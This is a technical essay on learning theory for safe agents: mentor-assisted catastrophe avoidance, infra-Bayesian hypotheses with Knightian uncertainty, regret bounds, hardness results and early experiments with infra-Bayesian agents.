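*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces Bayesian beliefs, which usually take too much computation, with a measure of similarity between situations. The reward at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, so the product of the rewards is the chance of avoiding it altogether. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. Total regret has to go to zero, because a small average loss per step could still add up to near-certain disaster. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does.

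They assume that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is almost as safe in a similar one, with a difference of at most L times the distance between the two. They prove that, under this assumption alone, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a fraction of its steps that shrinks toward zero can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

To see why, suppose L is 1 and situations are random points between 0 and 1. This range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each. A wrong action then adds an average risk of 0.000025. An agent that faces a million situations and asks 1,000 times learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections, so it has to guess in about 900,000 situations and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−11.25), or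 one in 77,000.

The mentor in this example follows 10,000 unrelated rules. If the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, the agent can succeed. It uses a standard learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action, and asks for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take that action. The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much harm each one can do.

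The 2025 paper extends this to environments where actions affect later states and the agent also has to earn reward. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and then act separately, so if the agent picks the wrong door, its regret includes all the reward it loses as a result. If an agent's total excess risk over T steps is r under every admissible definition of catastrophe, its regret is at most (T + 1)r. Since r shrinks toward zero as T grows, regret is sublinear.

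Ignoring logarithms and constants, both regret and the number of requests grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If n = 1, a million steps require about 32,000 requests. If n = 10, they require about 530,000, so the agent asks for help on more than half the steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected in advance could reduce the number of requests.

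The method also requires an agent that can perfectly measure how unfamiliar a situation is, and nobody knows how to build one. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* makes detecting unfamiliar situations one of its two central research questions, and notes that researchers have studied it more for image classifiers than for agents.

### When the agent is more able than its adviser

In all this work, the helper supplies what the agent in the two-door example could not safely discover on its own. The theorems show that the agent may need this help only rarely, and that the helper can be bad at the task. For example, if Kosoy's adviser has a 1% chance of taking the best action in each state, it would carry out a perfect 20-step plan with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. The agent can learn the steps one at a time and then carry out the plan every time, so it can far surpass its adviser without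 violating either assumption.

Safety is harder to guarantee, because the adviser has to be safe in every state where the agent might ask for help, including states the adviser would never have reached alone. For example, an agent might have written a program too complicated for its adviser to understand, and the next keystroke will run it. If some such programs would do irreversible harm, the adviser must never run those. A careful adviser could refuse to run anything it doesn't understand, but then it would never take the best action when that action is to run the program, which violates the second condition. The agent then can't learn that the program is safe, and its ability stays limited to what the adviser understands. To satisfy both conditions, the adviser has to distinguish harmless programs from fatal ones even when it can't understand them.

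An adviser's rare errors also matter. Kosoy's safety check depends only on whether the adviser might take an action, however rarely. If an adviser would make a fatal move one time in a thousand, the agent may come to treat that move as safe and make it at the first opportunity. The agents of Plaut and colleagues are instead roughly as risky as their mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per step has a 63% chance of causing one within a million steps, and the theorem allows the agent to do about as badly. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to abandon an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

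Cohen and colleagues offer the partial defence that a mentor only has to avoid causing danger, not recognize it. People may avoid some catastrophes because the actions that lead to them are too complicated to take by accident. A mentor's own behaviour is therefore a better safeguard than the mentor's approval of the agent's plans. This safeguard works as long as the agent stays in the kinds of situation that people create for themselves, which a pessimistic agent tends to do.

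Cohen and Hutter expect a pessimistic agent to outperform people even so, because people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They argue for this informally and prove it only in a toy example. In that example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time. The assumption of a safe mentor is therefore most plausible for an agent that does familiar work better than people do. If the agent is supposed to do things nobody has done before, the mentor may not know which actions are safe either.

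## What if the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses?

Kosoy's advised agent needs the truth to be among its hypotheses, and UCRL2's bound holds only if the world is a Markov decision process with a known number of states. An agent in the open world can't meet conditions like these, because the world contains the agent and is larger than it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, replaces complete hypotheses with partial ones, but it compares the agent with a lower standard.

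### Why the truth doesn't fit

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that to learn efficiently, an agent must typically be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each of its hypotheses in reasonable time, which usually means it can also simulate each one. The real world includes the agent's own computer and other agents of similar complexity, so simulating it takes more computation than the agent has.

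A bigger computer would not remove the problem. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is another program that runs the predictor and outputs whichever bit it considers less likely. This second program is only slightly longer and slower, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit of its output more than a 50% chance. AIXI has a similar difficulty because its hypotheses are all computable, which excludes worlds that contain another AIXI.

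A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true environment a probability above zero. This is hard to arrange for two learners who model each other. Kosoy and Pathak describe Alice and Bob, who play a known game and each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. Suppose the class contains only strategies with fixed probabilities, such as playing rock 40% of the time. Bob can do well against all of these by counting Alice's moves and adjusting, but a strategy that adjusts is not in the class, so Alice's assumption about Bob is false. Adding the counting strategies to the class may not solve the problem, because doing well against them may take a more complicated strategy that is still outside the class. The players need a class that contains a strategy that can learn to do well against every strategy in it. According to Kosoy and Pathak, finding a general and natural class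 of this kind was still an open problem in October 2026.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein made some progress with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. This avoids the infinite loop in which Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice. But many reflective oracles are possible, and Kosoy objects that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as if somebody had coordinated their designs in advance.

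### A Bayesian with only false hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches coin flips and assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at first. After seeing h heads in N flips, the agent uses Bayes' rule to predict heads on the next flip with probability (h + 1)/(N + 2). In fact, the flips come in runs, each twice as long as the last: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on.

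After ten runs, the agent has seen 341 heads in 1,023 flips and puts the chance of heads at 33%. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, which raises the estimate to 67%, and the 2,048 after that are all tails. The estimate never settles, but the agent becomes increasingly sure of it. After the tenth run, its belief about the bias has a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points.

An agent that acts can also lose reward in this way. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* has an example in which an agent chooses between a good and a bad action, and its choices don't affect what it observes. The observations happen to spell out a message in Morse code, promising a large reward if the agent keeps taking the bad action until a certain step. When no reward arrives, the next message contains an apology and a new promise. Suppose the agent's prior gives reasonable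 weight to hypotheses in which such promises are true, and very little to any other explanation of Morse code. Then the Bayes-optimal policy is to keep complying for a sizeable part of the agent's effective lifetime. The hypothesis class is learnable and contains no traps, but its guarantees don't cover a world in which the promises keep turning out to be false.

That prior is contrived, and one that broadly favours simplicity may do better. The essay cites a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a predictor that considers all computable sequences and favours simple ones. If every second bit is 1, the predictor learns this even when no program could generate the bits in between. But the theorem is about prediction, and the essay leaves open whether an agent that acts on such a prior would avoid being misled.

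### Competing with the best of a class

When the true world may not be among a learner's hypotheses, learning theorists usually turn to an agnostic guarantee, which makes no assumptions about the world. It ensures only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class, even if that strategy does badly. This suits forecasting, because a forecaster can score many rules against the same rainfall record.

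An agent has no such record, because it sees only the results of its own actions. In the password game, an agent competing with the best of 2^20 policies, each of which types a different password, has to try the passwords one after another. For bandits with no assumptions about payoffs, Kosoy and Pathak note that regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class. A class of 2^40 policies multiplies regret by about a million, and regret per step becomes small only after more than a trillion steps. They add that the agnostic problem in reinforcement learning usually requires an infeasible amount of data, and that good bounds are known only for very simple cases.

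Comparing the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight has another weakness when other agents respond to its behaviour. Suppose a neighbour helps the agent today only if the agent helped yesterday. If the agent had never helped, the neighbour would have stopped helping. But the hindsight comparison holds the neighbour's actions fixed, so never helping looks better because it would have saved effort.

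### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism still assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, but a hypothesis can leave some probabilities unspecified. In the bandit version, a hypothesis h gives each arm x a credal set h(x), which is a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. For example, if an agent knows only that at most 25 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, its credal set contains every distribution that gives red a chance between 0 and 25%. The set is closed because it includes both endpoints, and convex because it includes every mixture of its members. The agent has Knightian uncertainty, meaning it has no opinion about which of these distributions is more likely.

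In each round the agent picks an arm x, and an adversary picks any distribution in h*(x), where h* is the true hypothesis. The agent then sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. The adversary need not exist. It stands for everything the hypothesis leaves open, such as the weather, faulty hardware or the plans of other agents. The worst-case value of an arm is

v_h(x) = the minimum, over all distributions P in h(x), of the expected reward under P.

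V_h is the highest such value for any arm. Over T rounds,

Regret(T) = T · V_h* − expected total reward of the agent.

The comparison policy is chosen with knowledge of the true hypothesis but not of what the adversary will do. When actions have lasting effects, the theory compares whole policies in the same way, and the worst case covers every environment that the hypothesis allows. An ordinary hypothesis is the special case in which each credal set has a single member.

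An agent can make its hypotheses coarse enough for its computer to handle. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a method that simplifies the states of a Markov decision process and leaves the detailed dynamics unspecified, while still giving a performance guarantee for the full process.

### Zero regret and 400 lost

Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.5, while the adversary sets arm B's reward anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. The worst-case values are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so V is 0.5 and the standard for 1,000 rounds is a total reward of 500. An agent that always plays A gets 500 on average, so its infra-Bayesian regret is zero.

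Now suppose B in fact gives a reward of 0.9 every time. An agent that always played B would have earned 900, so the agent that stayed with A has an ordinary regret of 400. Its infra-Bayesian regret is still zero, because V depends only on what the hypothesis guarantees.

In return, the agent doesn't need to know how B's payoffs arise. They could be fixed, vary with the weather or be set by a rival who has read the agent's code. As long as they stay between 0.4 and 0.9, an agent with low infra-Bayesian regret earns close to 0.5 per round or more. A Bayesian who assumes that B's average payoff is fixed loses the guarantee if a rival changes it. The infra-Bayesian guarantee still holds when the agent is wrong about such details because it compares the agent with a lower standard. Kosoy and Pathak likewise say that competing with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than competing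 with the best hypothesis in hindsight.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent also has to revise its hypotheses as it learns, and applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in a set can make it abandon a good plan. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible worlds, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

- In the matching world, the agent gets 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 otherwise.
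- In the contrary world, it gets 0.5 after tails, whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

If the agent can't randomize, its best plan is to say "tails" every time. This earns 0.5 on average in the matching world and 0.75 in the contrary world, so it guarantees an average of at least 0.5. Naming the side it sees would earn 1 in the matching world but only 0.25 in the contrary one.

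The coin then lands heads. Heads had a chance of one half in both worlds, so neither is ruled out. If the agent now considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Both answers therefore have a worst case of 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping track of what each world would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* represents each possibility as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is an offset. Its value is λ times the expected reward under μ, plus b. When the agent observes an event L, the update has two parts:

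- λμ keeps only the histories in which L happens.
- b increases by λ times the expected reward, under μ, from the histories in which L doesn't happen.

The agent then rescales all the pairs together, which doesn't change how its options rank.

In the coin example, the agent would have said "tails" after tails. That branch gives offsets of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the matching world and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the contrary world. Before rescaling, saying "heads" has a value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the matching world and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in the contrary world. Saying "tails" has values of 0.5 and 0.75. The agent keeps to its plan because the worst case is 0.5 for "tails" and only 0.25 for "heads".

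When there is only one distribution, the offset adds the same constant to every option, and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. When there are several, the agent also has to track a separate weight for each. A distribution that assigned the observation a 1% probability keeps a hundredth of its weight, while one that assigned it 50% keeps half.

The tails branch still matters after the coin has landed heads, because a regret bound covers a policy's performance from the start. Measured from there, a policy of saying "heads" after heads guarantees only 0.25.

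### Newcomb's problem

Some environments respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

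*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* models this as a hypothesis with two branches. In one, the predictor expects the agent to take one box, and the opaque box is full. In the other, it expects the agent to take both, and the opaque box is empty. The hypothesis leaves open which branch is real. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction, the branch is logically impossible and its probability disappears. (This requires a generalization of credal sets in which probabilities may add up to less than 1.)

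The essay measures results as losses, from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. An impossible branch has zero probability and adds no loss, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. The worst-case loss is therefore 0 for taking one box, because that box is full, and 1 for taking both, because the same box is then empty. An agent that faces the problem repeatedly and has this hypothesis in its class must learn to take one box to achieve low regret.

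In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the contents and recommends taking one, but it does badly in another puzzle. A house has a 1% chance of termites that would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment is evidence that there are no termites. Yet a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, while a policy of refusing costs $10,000. The infra-Bayesian rule recommends refusing here and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because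 it compares whole policies by their results. A defender of causal decision theory might not accept that standard.

The method fails on one variant, in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take just that box after seeing it full. An agent with that policy would get $1 million. But the adversary can choose the branch in which the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and so leaves the second one empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the prediction. Every policy has a worst case of $1,000 or less, so an agent can have low regret even if it would take both boxes after seeing the second one full.

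The problem goes away if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake and the agent plays many times. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of never seeing a full box in 1,000 rounds is about 0.004%. The best policy for the hypothesis is then also the best policy for the real problem.

### Is worst-case reasoning too cautious?

An agent that planned only for an earthquake would get little done, even though one could strike at any moment. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this by having a prior over its hypotheses and averaging their worst-case values. If one hypothesis allows the same disaster whatever the agent does, that hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy and doesn't affect the choice.

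Learning can also narrow the range of outcomes the agent has to guard against. The agent that always played A gave up 400 in reward because its only hypothesis allowed B to yield as little as 0.4. Suppose its class also includes the hypothesis that B always yields at least 0.8. If this is true, V is at least 0.8, and always playing A has a regret of at least 300 over 1,000 rounds. To have low regret under both hypotheses, the agent has to try B.

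The agent can try B without risking much. If we ignore random variation in the payoffs, it can play B until its average payoff from B drops below 0.5, then switch to A for good. If B pays 0.4 from the start, the agent switches after one round and has lost 0.1. If B pays 0.9 for 100 rounds and 0.4 afterwards, the agent is 40 ahead when the payoff drops. It loses this lead over about 400 more rounds and ends at most 0.1 behind an agent that always played A. If B keeps paying 0.9, the agent earns 900. The original hypothesis already allowed this policy, and the additional one rules out always playing A.

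The essay *Knightian uncertainty* objects that worst-case reasoning isn't consistently cautious. In its example, an agent assumes it will get the worse of two boxes, then opens whichever drawer in that box has the higher expected value, even though 99% of the time that drawer loses $1,000. The essay concludes that such an agent is too defensive about one kind of uncertainty and as reckless as a Bayesian about the other. The same is true of infra-Bayesian agents, which maximize expected reward within each possibility. But infra-Bayesianism uses the worst case to get a lower limit on expected reward, which doesn't require the agent to be averse to gambles.

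A lower limit has its own weakness, because it allows an agent to waste unexpected good luck. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a person who keeps touching a hot stove, and with a sequence based on square numbers. To combine the two, suppose a bad day lowers the agent's reward by 10 and touching the stove lowers it by 1. The agent touches the stove every day as long as the bad days have been exactly those whose number isn't divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square. Once the pattern breaks, it never touches the stove again.

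If the agent's only hypothesis is that any day may be bad, the worst case is that every day is bad. The pattern then breaks on day 4, so the agent's strange habit adds 4 to its total loss, and its regret is negligible. But if the days follow the pattern, the agent burns its hand every day forever. About 61% of days are bad, so it loses about 7.1 per day. This is less than the 10 per day that its hypothesis allows, so the burns don't count as regret.

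A partial law is enough to rule out this habit. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that days divisible by 4 or 9 are always good. At most two-thirds of days can then be bad, so an agent that never touches the stove loses at most about 6.7 per day. An agent with the habit can lose 7.1 per day under this hypothesis, so a low-regret agent can't have it. The hypothesis only has to describe enough of the pattern that the remaining good luck doesn't make up for the burns.

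The essay describes this as an improvement on classical theory, but it is unclear how detailed such laws would have to be in a realistic world. One proposed shortcut is a hypothesis that limits the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove. If the limit applies to a fixed number of days, a long enough run of bad days refutes it. If it applies to the agent's whole lifetime, the hypotheses have to refer to how long the agent will live, and testing some of these hypotheses could take half its life.

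## What has been proved about infra-Bayesian learners, and can they be computed?

Kosoy and her co-authors have proved that algorithms can achieve low infra-Bayesian regret in several kinds of bandit problem, and in environments that have finitely many states and restart regularly. Finding an algorithm that a computer can run in reasonable time is harder, and they have done so only for a narrow class of problems.

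### Traffic lights and unpredictable drivers

Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another runs from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips is steady, and so is the average traffic on the third road, but the city doesn't know either average. Residents also switch between the beach and the cinema for reasons the city can't predict, such as the weather or the lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies both averages and leaves open how the leisure trips divide between the beach and the cinema.

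If a light is red for r seconds of a c-second cycle, a fraction r/c of drivers meet a red light and wait r/2 seconds on average, so the average wait over all drivers is r²/(2c) seconds. Suppose each cycle lasts 60 seconds and leisure trips are twice as common as trips on the third road. In the worst case, all the residents take the road with the longer red light, so the city gets the best guarantee by giving every road 30 seconds of red, for an average wait of 7.5 seconds per light. If the city knew that everybody would go to the beach, it could shorten the average wait by favouring that road, but infra-Bayesian regret does not include this missed improvement.

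The two standard theories of bandits don't cover this problem. One assumes that an arm's average payoff never changes. The other lets payoffs vary arbitrarily, but needs a small number of arms or payoffs that depend on the arm in some regular way. Payoffs here may not be regular, because drivers may abruptly change their habits when a red light gets slightly longer. Kosoy assumes that each hypothesis consists of linear equations about the average outcome, such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to 0.8 on average". The agent sees the whole outcome (here, the number of trips on each road) as well as its reward.

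Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, applies the optimism of UCB to these hypotheses. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and selects the one that guarantees the highest reward. It then repeatedly plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set substantially. If the average outcome fits the selected hypothesis, the agent has earned about as much as that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least as much as the true one guarantees. If it doesn't fit, the agent discards hypotheses, which can happen only a limited number of times before the remaining ones hardly differ in ways that affect reward.

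Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after T rounds is at most of order

(R/S) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T + Z² · C.

Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, W is the number of linear equations in each hypothesis, and C is the difference between the highest and lowest reward. R and S describe the geometry of the problem. The number of arms doesn't appear, because the algorithm plays only arms that are best for some hypothesis.

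### Why the geometry matters

S measures how steeply a hypothesis cuts through the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the average outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis restricts it to a straight line. If the line passes 0.995 from the centre, the part inside the disc is a chord that extends 0.1 to each side of its midpoint. If the line moves outward by 0.005, the chord shrinks to a single point. An error of 0.005 in locating the line can therefore change the worst-case reward by about 0.1. S is about 0.1 for this line and 1 for a line through the centre, where the same error would make little difference.

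R is a kind of condition number. It is large when changing some of a hypothesis's parameters affects its predictions far more than changing others by the same amount.

A better proof could not remove these parameters. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), the master's thesis behind the 2025 article, showed that in any bound of this form, the factor multiplying √T must grow almost as fast as √(1/S), at least as fast as the cube root of R, and at least in proportion to Z. In one family of problems with a two-dimensional space of hypotheses, R can be so large that regret after T rounds is still proportional to T.

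The thesis also gives a reason to build hypotheses from equations rather than from inequalities such as "this average is at least 0.4", which can leave part of the world unspecified too. When the arms are the points on the surface of a ball in D-dimensional space, regret grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)) for one family of hypotheses that come arbitrarily close to inequalities. With D = 21 this is T^0.9, and at that rate, halving the average regret per round takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

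Even with equations, the bound can be very weak. Kosoy describes a doctor who adjusts a patient's drug doses every month. The patient has three possible symptoms, one of which is too poorly understood to predict. Here R is at most 12, S is 1, Z is 10 and W is 5, so the factor multiplying √T is about 4,600, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each month's reward lies between −1 and 1, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about five million months. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

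### Hypotheses as bettors

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, by Appel and Kosoy, goes beyond linear problems by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Roughly, this coefficient measures how much an agent can lose per round without learning anything.

Suppose the agent has an estimate of what each action leads to, and decides how often to take each action. The agent can't easily rule out hypotheses that predict nearly the same results for those actions as the estimate does. The coefficient is the highest regret under any of these hypotheses when the agent chooses these frequencies to make that regret as low as possible. The coefficient depends on a number ε, which sets how close the predictions have to be. Over T rounds, the relevant ε is of order 1/√T.

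In one version of the password game, for example, each attempt is a single action. An agent that spreads its attempts evenly over 2^20 passwords tries each one so rarely that it can't rule any of them out until ε is below about 1/1,000. Until then, the coefficient stays close to 1, the full reward for winning. That value of ε corresponds to about a million rounds, roughly how long the agent needs to try every password.

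With credal sets, a vague hypothesis is consistent with any estimate inside its set, including one that is too optimistic. Suppose that, according to the true hypothesis, an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is in fact always 0.8. An agent that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis, but it overestimates the reward. The algorithm therefore has to limit both its errors and its excess optimism.

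It does this with an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the agent's predictions are the market's odds. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds fall outside its credal set, its bettor profits on average. Since no bettor can own more than the total, the odds can't stay wrong for long. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the expected errors, measured as squared distances between probability distributions, add up to at most about 12 over any number of rounds. One more bettor profits whenever the agent expects more reward than it gets, which keeps the total overestimate over T rounds to order √T.

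The market resembles logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements by simulating traders who bet on them. Kosoy finds this encouraging because infra-Bayesianism and logical induction both came from work on uncertainty about logical facts.

Appel and Kosoy use the coefficient to distinguish problems that an agent can learn at a reasonable rate from those it can't. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can keep its estimation errors low, regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound only about T^(1/2), leaving aside the effect of estimation errors.

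The theory has been applied to two cases. For linear problems, it replaces the factor Z² in the bound with Z. For the patient with Z = 10, this makes the bound about ten times smaller and the time before it becomes informative about a hundred times shorter, but that time is still thousands of years.

The other case is an environment with s states and a actions, in which the agent starts again after every H steps. Each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over the next state and reward. The paper treats the agent's policy for a whole episode as one action and everything it sees in that episode as one outcome. If the rewards within an episode satisfy a condition similar to adding up to at most 1, the regret over T episodes is at most of order H · √(s³aT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

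An earlier bound by Tian and colleagues grows like T^(2/3), faster than the new one. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes lower after about s⁷a episodes, or 40 million for 10 states and 4 actions. Tian and colleagues also showed why comparing the agent with the worst-case value is useful here. If regret instead compares the agent with the best policy in hindsight, some of these environments force a loss that grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

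Appel and Kosoy give no efficient algorithm for either case. Their agent has to weigh all its hypotheses against all its options before it acts. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in the environment with states.

### A growing ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case of the linear problem. In this case, the arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere, in any number of dimensions. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome.

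The agent can represent an arm x and an average outcome m as a list of numbers, (1, x, m). The lists that satisfy the true equations lie in a flat space, like a plane through the origin. The agent could learn this plane one direction at a time if there were no noise. Noise prevents it from being certain of any direction, so the algorithm uses an ellipsoid to record roughly where the plane lies.

The simpler version of the algorithm starts with a tiny sphere and works in blocks of n rounds:

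1. For each arm, it considers an average outcome possible if the list for that arm and outcome lies inside the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has no possible outcome, it chooses such an arm, because it knows too little about it. Otherwise, it chooses the arm with the highest worst-case reward over the outcomes it considers possible.
3. It plays that arm n times and averages the outcomes, which leaves an error of order 1/√n.
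4. If the list for the average outcome lies outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise, it leaves the ellipsoid unchanged.

The ellipsoid may never cover the whole plane, because the adversary may never choose some of the outcomes available to it. The agent's estimate of its worst case is then too optimistic, but this does no harm because the agent loses nothing from outcomes that never happen.

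If a block doesn't stretch the ellipsoid, the agent had considered its average outcome possible. Its average reward was therefore at least the worst case the agent had calculated, which is at most about 1/√n below the true V, so the block loses at most about √n in total. A block that stretches the ellipsoid can lose an amount proportional to n, but each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n stretches. Over T/n blocks, the total regret is of order n log n + T/√n. The best block length is about T^(2/3), which makes the regret of order T^(2/3) too, apart from logarithms. For a million rounds, the agent would use 100 blocks of 10,000.

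The better version can end a block early. It scores each arm over all outcomes, with a penalty for those far outside the ellipsoid, and stops playing an arm once the evidence against its current estimate is strong enough. This can happen after a few rounds if the average outcome is very surprising. The change reduces the regret from order T^(2/3) to order √T. For a million rounds, that is about 1,000 instead of 10,000, before constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak proved most of the T^(2/3) result themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then found the improvement to √T from their notes.

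Choosing the arm is the hard part, because the agent has to find the arm whose minimum reward is highest. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the minimum as a maximum, so that the agent can search for the arm and the worst case together. The result is a quadratic problem with at most nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. A known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

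### Corners make the problem hard

Kosoy had suspected that robust linear bandits lacked an efficient algorithm mainly because nobody had yet put in the work to find one. She was right about the special case, but not about the full class in her 2025 article. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small changes make the problem NP-hard. They count an algorithm as efficient only if it runs in polynomial time and its regret grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1, since an algorithm could meet a weaker standard by postponing the difficult computation.

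One such change replaces the ball of arms with a cube. An arm can then assign each point in a network of points joined by lines a number between −1 and 1. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which an arm's guaranteed reward rises with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all lines, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the numbers at a line's two ends. The sum is highest at a corner of the cube, where every number is −1 or 1. A corner divides the points into two groups. Each line between the groups adds 4 to the sum, and lines within a group add nothing. For a triangle, the best division separates one point from the other two and gives a sum of 8. For a network of 100 points, the cube has 2^100 corners, and finding the best division of a large network is a standard NP-hard problem called MAX-CUT.

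This shows that even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm. Learning is at least as hard, because one could run an efficient learner with low regret against a simulated adversary that follows the known hypothesis, and most of the learner's choices would be close to the best arm.

The problem is also hard if the arms form a ball but the outcomes form a simplex, the shape of all probability distributions over a finite list. This is a serious limit because outcomes are often naturally described by a finite list, as when the patient either has each symptom or doesn't. Drug doses and traffic light timings also range over boxes with corners, so neither of Kosoy's examples belongs to the tractable case. A small problem of this kind may still be easy to solve, since NP-hardness is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem.

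Keeping both balls doesn't help if the equations are slightly more general, with coefficients of the outcome that depend on the arm. Kosoy's proof of regret of order √T still covers these equations, so an agent can learn such problems from a reasonable amount of data. But no efficient algorithm can do so in general unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

The learner can still be hard to compute even when the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy to find. In Kosoy and Pathak's last example, each hypothesis specifies a group of k points in a network, and the best arm is to name that group. But an adversary can choose outcomes that fit every group whose points are all joined to each other. The agent then has to find such a group itself, which is another NP-hard problem.

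### Infra-Bayesian agents in code

In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presented the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. The agent uses its current beliefs to compute the guaranteed value of each policy, then follows the policy with the highest guaranteed value. It doesn't use any of the algorithms with regret bounds described above.

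As a check, Aryal and colleagues first gave the infra-Bayesian agent ordinary hypotheses, with no Knightian uncertainty. It behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits.

In the main test of Knightian uncertainty, arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change arbitrarily within these ranges at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Compared with the better arm, it loses at most 0.3 per step, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 can lose 0.5 per step, when they are 0.3 and 0.8. This difference depends on the prior, because a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities also plays arm 2 and does just as well.

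The paper lists as a limitation that the agent's ordinary regret grows in proportion to time, though its infra-Bayesian regret is never above zero here.

In another experiment, the agent also has to learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm sometimes gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but not over whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table start with a probability that the world is risky, and always take the action with the highest expected reward.

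| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
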